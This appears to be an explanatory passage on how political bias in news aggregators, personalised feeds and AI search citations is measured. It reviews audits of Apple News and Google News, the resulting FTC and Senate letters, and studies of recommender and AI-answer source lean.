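For a front page, spreading the same number of lists over several months is usually better than collecting them in two weeks, because the news changes more over that time. Checking more often within a day adds little. Gezici and colleagues saw no significant changes in the top ten news results even after 10 to 15 minutes. Always checking at the same hour, as AllSides did at 10 a.m., makes the days comparable but can't show whether the evening page differs.

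Sections of a page can also differ, so the auditor should decide in advance how much of the sample comes from each. The right share minus the left share was −0.54 in Apple's "Top Stories" and −0.42 in "Trending Stories". The difference between the two sections is 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.08, so two weeks of data can't establish which leans further left.

### What 150 to 300 articles can resolve

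The number of lists an auditor needs depends on how much they vary and how small a lean matters. If s is the standard deviation of the list scores and d is the smallest mean bias that should count as significant, then

number of lists = (1.96 × s / d)²

The scores in the Google and Bing study imply a standard deviation of about 0.3 for lists of ten. At that spread, detecting a mean bias of 0.10 takes about 35 queries, detecting 0.05 takes about 140, and detecting 0.02 takes about 860. With that many queries, an auditor has only an even chance of a significant result if the true bias is exactly the size given. An 80% chance takes about twice as many. Adding lists reduces the error due to chance, but not errors in the labels or the reference.

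Most audits of news aggregators use between 150 and 300 articles and report the left share. The table shows the margins of error for samples of this size when the share is near 50%. The last column shows the margins when the articles are so alike that they carry only half as much information as independent ones.

| Articles per audit | Margin for one audit | Smallest significant gap between two audits | The same gap with similar articles |
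|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | ±8 points | 11 points | 16 points |
| 300 | ±6 points | 8 points | 11 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 4 points | 6 points |

Audits of this size can easily establish that Apple and Google showed far more articles from the left than from the right. They are much less useful for comparing the two platforms. The left share of rated articles was 66% for Apple and 74% for Google. That 8-point gap is within the margin of error of about 10 points, even if every article is independent.

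Small changes from year to year are also hard to detect. AllSides says the left share on Google News has risen steadily, starting with an increase from 61% in 2022 to 63% in 2023. The first figure comes from 151 articles collected over five days before the midterm elections, and the second from 494 collected over two weeks. The margin of error for the difference is about 9 points, so those two audits provide no evidence of a rise. The 12-point increase from 2022 to 2025 just exceeds its margin of 10, but it would fall within the margin if similarity among the articles made the margin a quarter wider.

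A larger change can be hard to attribute to chance even if the articles are not independent. In AllSides' *NewsBreak Bias Analysis, 2025* (2025), the left share fell from 80% of 210 articles in 2023 to 60% of 140 in 2025. This 20-point drop is twice the margin of error for independent articles, so chance could plausibly explain it only if each article provided less than a quarter as much information as an independent one.

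Splitting a small audit into sections makes the estimate for each section much less precise. Weinzierl and Mastrine (2025), in *SmartNews Bias Analysis, 2025*, collected 280 articles from four sections of the app, and 29% came from the left. The margin of error is about 5 points for the whole app but about 11 points for a section with a quarter of the articles.

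## What have audits of Apple News and Google News found?

Two organisations regularly count which outlets appear on Apple News and Google News. AllSides samples each platform for two weeks every year or two, and the Media Research Center has recorded the top 20 stories every morning since November 2025. In their latest data, between 66% and 74% of the rated articles came from outlets on the left and less than 5% from outlets on the right. The two organisations disagree about which platform is more one-sided, and neither has evidence of why the platforms chose those outlets.

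### Four years of Google News

AllSides samples the "Top Stories", "U.S." and "World" sections of Google News because Google doesn't personalise them. The 218 articles that Weinzierl and Mastrine collected in November 2025 came from 32 outlets, and Fox News was the only one on the right.

According to AllSides, the left's share of Google News articles rose from 61% in 2022 to 63% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025. These are shares of all articles, including unrated ones. AllSides doesn't give the full breakdown for 2024, but it does for the other years, so readers can also calculate the left's share of rated articles in those years.

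| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 151 | 494 | 218 |
| From the left | 61% | 63% | 73% |
| Centre | 25% | 16% | 25% |
| From the right | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| Unrated | 11% | 15% | 1% |
| Left share of rated articles | 69% | 74% | 74% |
| Mean lean of rated articles | −0.81 | −0.66 | −0.84 |

Among rated articles, the left share was the same in 2023 and 2025. If the unrated outlets of 2023 had much the same politics as the rated ones, the reported rise between those years disappears. That would leave only the five-point increase from 2022 to 2023, which is within the margin of error for samples of that size.

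The mean lean doesn't rise or fall steadily either, partly because AllSides changed its ratings. In 2022, CNN supplied 15% of the articles and AllSides rated it Left, but by 2023 AllSides had moved it to Lean Left. If CNN had been rated Lean Left in both years, the 2022 mean would have been −0.64, almost the same as in 2023.

There is stronger evidence that the share of articles from right-leaning outlets fell. About 30 of the 494 articles in 2023 came from such outlets, compared with two of 218 in 2025. That gap is about four standard errors if the articles are independent, and still about two if each carries only a quarter as much information as an independent article would. But the fortnight sampled in November 2025 may have been unusual, because the Media Research Center found a right-leaning share of 4% on Google News over the year that began that month.

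AllSides' older audits can't extend the series because their designs were different. Its 2018 audit found a mix of 65% left, 20% centre and 16% right, but included search results and gave extra weight to the top five links. In August 2019, AllSides looked at the first three articles in Google Search's "Top Stories" box for ten queries about the mass shootings in El Paso and Dayton. Of 522 results, 70% came from outlets on the left, 4% came from outlets on the right, and a quarter came from CNN.

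AllSides has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells bias audits to news companies and runs a news feed that competes with the aggregators it rates. It calls that feed the internet's most balanced aggregator, citing a mix of 36% left, 30% centre and 34% right. Its editors pick articles from across the spectrum to achieve this balance, so the feed is bound to do well by a standard of equal thirds. Weinzierl and Mastrine don't apply that standard in their reports. They write that whether an aggregator should be more balanced is a philosophical or ethical question outside their analysis, and that they didn't investigate intent. But in an interview reported by Fox Business, Mastrine said that people who rely on these companies "are not getting a balanced view".

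### A year of daily counts

The Media Research Center's count covers many more days. Its researchers label each outlet with AllSides' ratings. Moon reports that, of the 6,849 stories from rated outlets that Apple News featured in the first year, 4,832 (71%) came from the left and 81 (1%) from the right, which leaves 1,936 (28%) from Centre outlets. Among 6,317 Google News stories, 239 (4%) came from the right. The Center's researchers concluded that MSN, Microsoft's news service, also heavily favours the left, but that Apple is several times worse than its competitors. The Center also reports that none of the 4,000 articles Apple and MSN together carried in the first 100 days came from the New York Post.

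The researchers changed their method during the year. In January 2026, they took the first 20 stories each day from outlets AllSides had rated, at 10 a.m. until the 12th and at 8:30 a.m. after that. In February, they took the first 20 stories each day whether or not the outlet was rated, for a total of 560, and calculated the shares from the 530 whose outlets were rated.

The January count included some items that were not rated news articles. Fox Business reports that the 620 stories included 27 items from Apple itself, mostly links to its daily podcast, and 30 from The Athletic, a sports site that AllSides had listed as unrated in October. Leaving out these 57 items would raise the left share from 71% to 78% if the Center had counted them all as Centre, or lower it to 68% if it had counted them all as left.

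The Center is a conservative advocacy group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal media bias. According to Straight Arrow's *Google disputes report it shielded Abdul El-Sayed from critical news stories*, the Republican donor Robert Mercer has given the Center at least $20.4 million since 2008 through a family foundation. Its president, David Bozell, also leads ForAmerica, another conservative group. The Center's politics and funding are a good reason to separate its counts from its interpretation of them. Anyone can look up the ratings it used, but fully checking the counts requires copies of the same pages saved on the same mornings.

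### Which platform is more one-sided?

The table compares the two organisations' results, using only rated articles.

| | AllSides, autumn 2025 | Media Research Center, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, left share | 66% | 71% |
| Apple, right share | 3% | 1% |
| Apple, left-to-right ratio | 21 | 60 |
| Google, left share | 74% | 72% (May 2026 only) |
| Google, right share | 1% | 4% |
| Google, left-to-right ratio | 80 | about 19 |

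Google's left share in the last column comes from NewsBusters' *Google News Pushes Election Doom as Trump Allies, UK Reform Score Wins*, which counts 393 left, 141 centre and 10 right stories in May 2026. The ratio of 19 assumes that this left share held all year.

Google is about four times as one-sided as Apple by the ratio in AllSides' data, but Apple is about three times as one-sided as Google in the Center's. Both results depend on small numbers of right-leaning stories. AllSides found only four on Apple and two on Google, and the Center's larger counts come from a different part of the page. In the Center's data, the two platforms also have nearly the same share of left-leaning stories. Whether Apple is the worst of the news apps therefore depends on the auditor and the formula.

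Both audits found that Apple News and Google News lean left. The right share minus the left share is −0.63 and −0.69 for Apple in the two audits, and −0.73 and about −0.68 for Google. Reclassifying the Wall Street Journal as right-leaning, as some critics would, narrows Apple's gap but does not close it.

The two organisations' agreement doesn't confirm the labels, because both use AllSides' ratings. Van Zandt (2021), in *Apple News*, used Media Bias/Fact Check's own ratings and also found a strong preference for the left among Apple's sources. Van Zandt doesn't accuse Apple of doing this deliberately, and suggests that the algorithm and the lean of mainstream media could explain it.

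AllSides' method gives different results for different aggregators. AllSides' *Bing News Bias Analysis, 2025* (2025) reports a mix much like Google's, with 72% from the left and 5% from the right. But on SmartNews, Weinzierl and Mastrine found 29% from the left, 34% from Centre outlets and 8% from the right. An aggregator can evidently offer American news without taking most of it from outlets that AllSides rates as left.

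### What academic audits found earlier

Most academic audits of Google are several years old and examined its search engine rather than Google News. In the best-known audit, Trielli and Diakopoulos of Northwestern University found about three left-leaning articles for each right-leaning one in the "Top Stories" box in November 2017. Much of that lean was already in the supply of articles. Hartzer reports that the researchers chose their search terms by hand each day from Google Trends, concentrating on people and events in the news.

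In the same data, 20 of the 678 outlets received more than half of all impressions (each appearance of an article in the box counts as one impression). CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post together received 23%.

Researchers found similar concentration in Apple News around 2018. During a 62-day audit described in the Columbia Journalism Review, Apple's editors used 87 outlets in "Top Stories", and an algorithm used 83 in "Trending Stories". The most-used fifth of outlets supplied 76% of the editors' articles and 84% of the algorithm's. Only CNN and the Washington Post were among the ten most common outlets in both sections.

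The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, studied Apple's newsletters. Of the 390 articles that Apple's American editors recommended, only 14 came from regional publishers, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. These figures don't measure political lean. But if AllSides rates most large national newsrooms Left or Lean Left, a preference for those newsrooms would produce a left-leaning score even if the editors ignored politics.

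Audits that label outlets by their audiences have found a milder lean in Google Search. Kawakami and colleagues found that its news panels for presidential candidates averaged only slightly left of zero in 2019, the same year AllSides found 70% of results on the left. The two audits used different labels and different queries, and either difference could explain the gap. Robertson and colleagues also used audience labels, and found that people engaged with more partisan news than Google's results showed them.

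In *Seek and you shall find*, The Economist's journalists found no favouritism towards the left in Google's results after accounting for outlets' reach and accuracy. They cautioned that this doesn't prove Google is impartial, because they used a browser with no history, and Google could in theory show unbiased links only to users without one.

### From a monthly count to a warning letter

In January 2026, the Center counted 440 Apple News stories from left-leaning outlets, 180 from centrist outlets and none from right-leaning outlets. President Donald Trump reshared a New York Post report on the study, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), the part of the Center that ran the study. On 11 February, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook.

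The count changed as politicians repeated it. On a web page, the White House attributes all 620 stories to left-leaning organisations, 180 more than the Center counted. It also accuses Apple, Google and MSN of acting intentionally, though a count of outlets can't establish intent. The Dallas Express reports that in April the White House press secretary also promoted AllSides' figures for Google, Yahoo and Bing.

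Ferguson didn't claim that the law requires balance. He wrote that the FTC is "not the speech police" and can't make Apple curate news to suit an ideology. He relied instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC describes three ways in which favouring articles for their politics might break that law:

- It could contradict the company's terms of service.
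- It could go against what consumers reasonably expect, so that failing to disclose it would be a material omission.
- It could cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs.

All three require the company to have promoted or suppressed articles because of the perceived political viewpoint of the articles or their publisher. The letter's evidence doesn't establish this. A lawyer at the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out that Ferguson cited only two sources, a New York Post article and the Center's own work. Editors who simply preferred a few familiar newsrooms could have produced the same count.

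The terms of service are a weak basis for a case against Apple. Tani (2026), in *Apple News' political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure*, argues that they promise no particular results. People might still expect neutral selection whatever the terms say, but the FTC would need evidence of what Apple's users expect, such as a survey, and the Center's data contain none. An injury would also be hard to show because readers can easily open another news app.

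Apple tells users on its support page, quoted by Weinzierl and Mastrine, that editors vet the stories in "Top Stories" for "quality and accuracy". Internal messages showing that editors had rejected accurate articles for being conservative would be much better evidence of deception than any left-to-right ratio.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, followed with a letter on 19 February. Blackburn (2026) asked Cook whether Apple had ever excluded or demoted right-leaning outlets because of bias, how much editors and algorithms each decide, whether Apple had audited itself, and how a publisher could appeal. She also requested internal data on the political spread of the stories Apple had featured, with a deadline of 4 March. She didn't ask for the stories that editors considered and passed over, which would be more informative because outsiders can already count the featured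 ones.

### Did Apple change its selection?

On 13 February, two days after Ferguson's letter, Apple's morning list included a right-leaning story after 99 days without one. NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion* (2026) counts eight such stories by the end of the month, seven from Fox News and one from The Telegraph. A Fox News story about the war in Ukraine counts twice because it stayed on the list for two days. The Center's vice president, Dan Schneider, called the increase a public-relations strategy.

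The later data make that harder to judge. In March, the right's share fell below 1%, which is at most five stories. If the Center's year began on 1 November 2025, nearly all of the 81 right-leaning stories must have appeared after the letter, at an average of about two a week. At that rate, a 99-day gap would be almost impossible by chance, so Apple's selection probably did change.

However, AllSides had found four right-leaning stories on Apple News in two weeks of October 2025, which is also two a week. The long gap may therefore have been an exception, after which Apple returned to its earlier practice. This comparison is rough because AllSides looked at different parts of the app. The letter, the publicity around it and the news itself are all possible causes of the change.

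The Center wasn't satisfied, and on 30 November 2026 Bozell sent Ferguson a four-page letter asking for a further investigation (Cornelio, 2026, *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News*). Bozell questioned whether Apple's practices match its terms and public statements, repeating the deception argument. Apple had a new chief executive by then, John Ternus, but the Center's figures still showed Apple News leaning heavily left. AppleInsider's *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026) blames the Center's research methods for the pattern and accuses the Center of misunderstanding the service.

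### How Apple and Google have responded

Apple has said little. It told Fox Business that the app offers more than 3,000 publications, including Fox News, the New York Post and the Washington Examiner, and that users can follow or block outlets. This doesn't answer a complaint about "Top Stories", because Apple's editors choose those articles and blocking an outlet has no effect there. Apple didn't immediately respond to questions about the FTC letter, according to Fortune's *Trump's FTC chief says he's not the 'speech police'* (2026).

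A Google spokesperson criticized the Center's method in July 2026, in response to a study of one Senate candidate. The spokesperson told Straight Arrow that the Center had checked Google News once a day from a single account, although the service updates all day and adapts to users' interests and location. Schneider compared the daily check to a blood test, which doesn't have to run continuously to be valid, and said that checking at other times had made no meaningful difference.

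Schneider's answer deals with timing but not with location or personalisation. AllSides partly avoids the problem by recording only sections that Google doesn't personalise, and it still found a large lean. The objection may apply more to the Center's Apple data. Apple's "Top Stories" held about six stories a day in AllSides' audit, so a top-20 list must include stories from further down the app, where a personalised "For You" section often appears. The Center didn't name the sections it used when it described its February method.

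### Are the editors choosing for quality?

Apple says its criteria are quality and accuracy, and some evidence fits that explanation. Even Moon's study for the Center found that Apple and Google favour outlets with good reliability ratings, though she treats the raters as biased too.

Quality can't easily explain every article that Apple and Google chose. BuzzFeed and HuffPost were among Apple's five most common sources in October 2025. In April 2026, Google promoted a Daily Beast story about a doctor's alarm over Trump's "dementia signs", one of the examples NewsBusters collected. Quality explains Apple's "Top Stories" better than its "Trending Stories", where all the HuffPost articles appeared.

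A better test would compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar reliability ratings, output and audiences. If editors chose only for quality, both groups should appear about equally often. A large gap would suggest that something else influenced their choices, which could be politics but could also be a preference for certain subjects or a certain style. The test would be imprecise if only a few large right-leaning outlets had high reliability ratings.

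### Are there enough conservative articles to choose from?

The lean of a platform's results depends partly on which articles publishers supply. In 2018, John Gable, AllSides' chief executive, said Google's results leaned left because most online news, and most reading of it, came from a left perspective (quoted in Media Bias Fact Check's *Google News results favor left-leaning media, report finds*, 2018). Google replied that its goal was to give users the most relevant answers.

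Apple News has access to the best-known conservative outlets, so a lack of access can't explain their absence. Apple lists Fox News and the New York Post among its publications, and Tani adds The Daily Wire and National Review. The New York Times left Apple News in 2020, so the left's large share doesn't depend on its most prominent newspaper, although the same company owns The Athletic.

Apple also has some control over which outlets appear in Apple News. The Daily Mail told British regulators in September 2025 that Apple had "arbitrarily" kept it out of the British version of the app several times since 2022. Tani reports that Apple then admitted the newspaper. An auditor who compares Apple's front page only with the outlets already in the app would miss any bias in which outlets Apple admits.

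Readers' preferences probably explain only part of the lean. In a 2014 Pew survey cited by Weinzierl and Mastrine, 37% of Google News readers were on the left and 20% on the right, a ratio of about 2 to 1. Both audits found far larger ratios among the articles. Readers may have changed since 2014, but right-leaning outlets still have large audiences. The six right-leaning outlets on Press Gazette's list of leading news websites, including Fox News, received more than 414 million visits in April 2026, according to NewsBusters.

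### What outlet counts miss

Neither organisation's main count accounts for the articles' content. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania point out that articles from one publisher can vary widely in lean. Apple's and Google's scores could therefore overstate or understate the lean of the articles themselves.

The eight right-leaning stories on Apple News in February included ones about rising rates of colon cancer, a delayed NASA launch and the arrest of the former Prince Andrew. More stories like these would move Apple's score to the right without giving readers many more conservative arguments. Conversely, the Center's examples of slanted headlines on Apple News in April include one from the Wall Street Journal about House Republicans rebuking Trump, which the Center counts as Centre in its own tally.

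Looking at one subject at a time makes the articles more comparable but leaves very few of them. In *Apple News Dishes on Trump, GOP Primaries*, Moon (2026) counted 15 left-leaning and three right-leaning stories about Republican primaries in May. She gives these as 63% and 13% of the coverage, which implies a total of only about 24 stories. The 13% share for right-leaning stories is also roughly ten times their usual share on Apple News, so the same figures could support the claim that Apple used more conservative sources than usual for this subject.

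The Center's study of Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, did examine content. Its researchers rated headlines as positive or negative and found no negative ones about El-Sayed in Apple's or Google's morning top 20 between November 2025 and 21 July 2026. They also collected at least 104 critical stories from the right and 13 from the left. Neither platform had featured any of these stories, which the researchers called a blackout.

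Each platform had room for only about 5,300 stories on those mornings to cover the whole country's news, so most stories about any one state's primary would have been left out anyway. Straight Arrow notes that the Center has no evidence that Apple or Google considered and rejected any of the 117 stories. Showing favouritism would require a comparison, such as with the number of positive headlines about El-Sayed that appeared, or the number of negative ones about similar Republican candidates.

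## Does the measure work for personalised feeds and AI answers?

Everyone who opened Apple's "Top Stories" on 6 October 2025 saw the same six articles, so one score could describe the page. A personalised feed shows a different list to every user. If half the users get only left-wing articles and the other half get only right-wing ones, the platform's average score is 0 even though no user saw a balanced list.

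The score still works for feeds if the auditor calculates it for each user and reports more than the average score. It works less well for AI assistants, because a typical answer cites few news articles and paraphrases them.

### Three numbers for a feed

Besides the average of all users' scores, an auditor can report how widely the scores spread and how far each user's list is from what that user has read before. Let h be the average lean of a user's reading history and b the average lean of the list the platform then shows. The distance is |b − h|. Because this omits direction, the table also gives an outward shift, which is positive when the list leans further towards the user's own side than the history did.

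Each of these four invented feeds has equal numbers of left-wing readers (h = −0.6) and right-wing readers (h = +0.6), on a scale from −1 to +1.

| Feed | Lists for left readers | Lists for right readers | Average | Standard deviation | Distance from history | Outward shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| B | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
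| D | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −1.2 |

Feed B gives people more of what they already read, and feed D gives them the other side's articles. Their averages and standard deviations are the same, so only the comparison with reading histories tells them apart. A distance of 0 isn't necessarily good, because it means only that the platform hasn't changed the lean of what people read.

Short histories make the distance unreliable. Suppose readers each pick four articles by coin toss, and a recommender picks five more for each of them in the same way. The average distance is 0.55, although neither the readers nor the recommender favours a side. Among readers whose four articles happened to lean one way, the outward shift averages −0.6, so the recommender appears to be moderating their views even though they have no political preference. An auditor can avoid this by using half of each history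 to decide which side a reader is on and the other half to calculate the shift.

### Recommenders tested on readers and simulated readers

*Towards Analyzing the Bias of News Recommender Systems* (Alam, Iana and colleagues, 2022), an early study of this kind, used German articles about refugees and migration. Participants each chose and read four articles, and four different programs then generated five recommendations per person. Three look for articles whose text resembles what the person has read. The fourth, RippleNet, follows links between the people, places and organisations that the articles mention instead of using their text.

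A language model labelled each article as for (+1) or against (−1) on questions such as "Are you in favor of refugees coming to Germany?" These scores measure stance on each question, so they don't place the articles on a left-right scale. The last two columns show how many of the 1,174 users had a list with the same sign as their history, and how many had one with the opposite sign.

| | Average stance | Same side as history | Opposite side |
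|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | −0.05 | | |
| Articles users had read | −0.11 | | |
| TF-IDF (text) | −0.14 | 600 | 358 |
| Word2vec (text) | −0.17 | 575 | 367 |
| Transformer (text) | −0.14 | 575 | 374 |
| RippleNet (links) | −0.08 | 470 | 471 |

The averages are all slightly negative and differ little, but the counts differ more clearly. When both the user's history and the list leaned to one side, TF-IDF matched the user's side 63% of the time. RippleNet matched it half the time, about as often as a program that ignored the user's views.

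Alam and colleagues conclude that the text-based programs amplify users' opinions. The counts support a weaker claim, because a list on the same side as a user's history could be equally one-sided or more moderate. On this question, only Word2vec's average was significantly further from zero than the users' own. The labels are also uncertain, because the model had to label every article for or against, with no neutral option, and the researchers left a human check of its labels to later work.

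*Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 simulated users based on nine political groups from a Pew survey, from "solid liberals" (20% of the users) to "core conservatives" (15%). Each user had a history of 20 articles, labelled from −2 to +2 with AllSides' ratings of the outlets. A conventional recommender then suggested ten articles that similar users had liked, and a new one drew on users with opposing views.

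| Recommender | Signed average | Mean absolute bias | Normalised entropy | Distance from history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users | −0.17 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Opposing users | −0.28 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.64 |

The conventional recommender's lists averaged −1.56 for solid liberals and +1.39 for core conservatives, while the new recommender's group averages all fell between −0.52 and +0.05. The conventional recommender looks less biased by the signed average because that average weights each group's score by its size, which lets opposite leanings cancel out. The new lists' higher entropy confirms that they also contained a wider mix of articles, and didn't just swap one side's articles for the other's.

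The last column uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps articles would have to move along the five-category scale to turn one mix into another. If someone's history is half Left and half Lean Left, and the new list is half Lean Left and half Centre, the distance is 1. Unlike the divergences used to compare a list with a reference distribution, this distance accounts for the order of the categories. But it doesn't show whether the new list is further left or further right, so an all-Left list and an all-Centre list are both at distance 1 from a history of only Lean Left articles.

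Earl and colleagues calculated this distance separately for each topic. A third recommender, which also drew on opposing users but chose them by a simpler method, had the lowest mean absolute bias of the three, at 0.17. But all 107 technology articles it recommended to core conservatives came from outlets rated Left, while its lists for the same group averaged −0.35 across topics. One user's score can therefore hide opposite leans on different topics, just as a platform's average can hide opposite leans among users.

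The simulation shows how the measures behave, but it is weak evidence about real feeds, because its users click with probabilities derived from survey answers and nobody knows whether real readers click that way.

### Test accounts on X before the 2024 election

Outsiders can't see real users' feeds on X (formerly Twitter), so Ye, Luceri and Ferrara created 120 accounts for *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2025). Thirty followed left-leaning news outlets and leading Democrats, 30 followed right-leaning outlets and leading Republicans, 30 followed a balanced mix, and 30 followed nobody. The researchers saved each account's "For You" feed four times a day from 2 October to 19 November 2024, collecting 9.79 million posts in all.

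Researchers studying X scored the accounts it recommended, not news articles, and counted only accounts that the test account didn't already follow. In a feed of 500 posts, a post's weight halves about every 58 positions, so the first 100 posts carry 70% of the total weight. That 70% comes from research on TikTok and YouTube, where the most-viewed fifth of an account's videos get more than 70% of its views. This figure measures how views are divided among videos, so it is weak evidence of how far people scroll.

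The accounts that followed nobody show what X recommends before a user follows anyone. Each share below is a fraction of the exposure that went to the most recommended accounts.

| Accounts counted | From the right | From the left | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 30% | 13% | +0.17 |
| Top 50 | 35% | 22% | +0.13 |
| Top 100 | 31% | 21% | +0.11 |

The default feed leaned right under equal shares, though less so as the researchers counted more accounts. The balanced test accounts got a roughly even mix. A single average over all four groups would have hidden the differences between the groups and depended on how many accounts of each kind the researchers created.

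For partisan accounts, Ye and colleagues used the balanced accounts as the reference. If E is how often a recommended account appears per 1,000 posts, after weighting for position, its amplification in left-leaning feeds is

amplification = (E in left feeds + 1) / (E in balanced feeds + 1) − 1

An account with an E of 5 in left feeds and 3 in balanced ones has an amplification of (5 + 1)/(3 + 1) − 1, or 50%. Adding 1 to both numbers stops very rare accounts from producing huge ratios. Left-leaning test accounts saw more of left-wing commentators and less of right-wing ones, and right-leaning test accounts saw the reverse. The most favoured commentators on each side were amplified by more than 50%.

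This shows that X's recommendations depended on which accounts a user followed. It doesn't show that X pushed users further from the centre than the accounts they followed, because a feed that exactly matched a partisan user's follows would also differ from a balanced user's feed. Testing for a push would require scoring the followed accounts on the same scale as the recommended ones. The test accounts also never clicked, liked or replied, so the results don't cover how X uses that information.

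### YouTube's news section in the French campaign

A feed's average lean can also match almost none of the items in it. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, studied the French "National News" section of YouTube from 17 January to 10 April 2022, the last months before the first round of the presidential election. Their automated browsers ran about 12,000 sessions, each starting with no viewing history. In each session, a browser opened a random video from the section, let autoplay choose the next four, and recorded about 20 recommendations beside each video.

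The researchers gave political labels only to channels of politicians and people clearly affiliated with a party. The paper contains two sets of counts for them.

| | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in the main text | 444,116 | 480 | 643 | 292 | 150,927 |
| Counts in the statistical models | about 88,000 | 436 | 334 | 249 | about 15,000 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because its channels belong to a larger category of YouTube creators that received only about 303,000 of the 1.31 million recommendations. The second row fits, since it adds up to 1.31 million together with the neutral and unlabelled channels. In both rows, the three moderate groups have 1% or less of the labelled recommendations.

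With the five groups coded from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), the mean lean is −0.98 in the first row and −1.41 in the second. Moderate left-wing politicians are nearly absent here, although a mean of −0.98 would normally suggest a feed full of them. Figeac and colleagues describe the pattern as favouring both extremes rather than one side. This correctly describes the shape of the distribution, but the far left still had three to six times as many recommendations as the far right.

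Most of this imbalance was present from the first step of each session. Watching a far-left or far-right video raised the odds of being recommended more videos of that kind, but the political mix changed little over the five steps. The mix of source types changed more, with recommendations of television channels falling from about 96,000 at the first step to 74,000 at the fifth, while those of YouTube creators rose from 51,000 to 65,000.

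The political labels cover only about 8% of all recommendations and leave out television channels and newspapers, so they don't show whether the section as a whole leaned left. The researchers also had no count of the videos each party published. This matters for the figures they name, such as Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the main far-left candidate, because a politician with many popular videos would appear often even if YouTube's recommendations didn't take politics into account. Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the platform's effect from the supply of videos.

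### What people are offered and what they choose

Test accounts and history-free browsers measure what a platform offers. What people read can be more one-sided, as Robertson and colleagues found for Google users. So, at least in search, a one-sided reading history isn't evidence of one-sided results.

The finding also complicates the use of reading histories as a reference. Suppose a left-wing user's search results average −0.1, but the articles the user opens average −0.3. A feed that learns to match those clicks will also average −0.3. Its distance from the user's reading history is 0, but it is three times as far left as the search results the user chose from. An auditor who has both records should compare the feed with each, because the results shown are the better reference for the platform's own effect, and the articles opened are the better reference for whether the feed matches the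 user's taste.

### AI answers as lists of citations

An AI search system reads web pages and writes an answer with links to some of them. An auditor can treat these links as a list and score the linked outlets. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) does this for a public dataset in which people put their own questions to two systems at once and picked the better answer. The dataset contains more than 65,000 answers that 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity produced from March to May 2025.

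Of the 366,087 citations, 32,865 (9%) were to news outlets. Yang scored each outlet from −1 to +1 by the politics of the Twitter users who shared it, and counted scores between −0.33 and +0.33 as centre.

| Provider | Left | Centre | Right | Right share minus left share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | −0.14 |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | −0.26 |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | −0.22 |

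(The paper's text has the centre shares of Google and Perplexity the other way round, but Google's shares would then add up to 102%, so the two numbers were probably swapped.)

These scores are much closer to zero than those of Apple News and Google News, but the labels could explain a large part of the difference. Yang classes the New York Times, CNN, The Guardian and the Associated Press as centre, while AllSides places all four on the left. The Associated Press alone supplied 12.2% of OpenAI's news citations, so relabelling it as left would change OpenAI's score from −0.14 to −0.26. Green and colleagues also based their scores on Twitter users, as Yang did, but their score for the New York Times is well outside Yang's centre range.

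The labels cover 98.6% of the news citations, but they can be misleading for foreign sites. The people in the dataset asked about all kinds of subjects, in many languages, and the systems often cited such sites. For example, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC both count as left because of which Americans shared them on Twitter, which is weak evidence of where they stand in Chinese or Russian politics.

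The political lean of the cited sources didn't seem to affect which AI answer people preferred. Yang examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user preferred one. The shares of left, centre and right outlets had no significant effect on the choice, whereas users tended to prefer longer answers. Most of the questions weren't political, so the result might not hold for questions about elections.

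### Further left than what?

Other studies compare AI systems with ordinary search tools, and their results look contradictory at first.

Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, asked three models for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, every evening for a week in May 2025, and searched Google News for the same topics. GPT-4o-Mini returned almost as many links as Google News (1,657 against 1,677), but its links led to 127 outlets, compared with 291 for Google News. The main findings held when the request described the reader as rich or poor, male or female, young or old, and politically left or right.

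*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) compared Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its results pages, with the ordinary results for the same queries. They used about 11,400 real search queries and collected results from 243 countries in 2024 and 2025.

In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a collection of left- and right-leaning articles from 2024. They compared the articles that language models cited with those chosen by standard retrieval programs, such as one that ranks articles by the query words they contain.

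| Study | Compared with | Result for the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | Equal shares | Further left |
| Minici and colleagues | Google News | GPT-4o-Mini and, slightly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet further right, Gemini 2.0 Flash slightly further left |
| Aral and colleagues | Ordinary Google results | Fewer left sources, more centre and right ones |
| Dai and colleagues | Standard retrieval programs | Further left |

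The first three results are compatible. Several audits have found that Google's news results lean left, so an AI system can be to the right of Google and still cite far more left-wing outlets than right-wing ones. Dai and colleagues used a different baseline, a text-matching program that doesn't use ranking signals such as an outlet's popularity. Differences in the models, questions and labels could also affect the results, and companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies.

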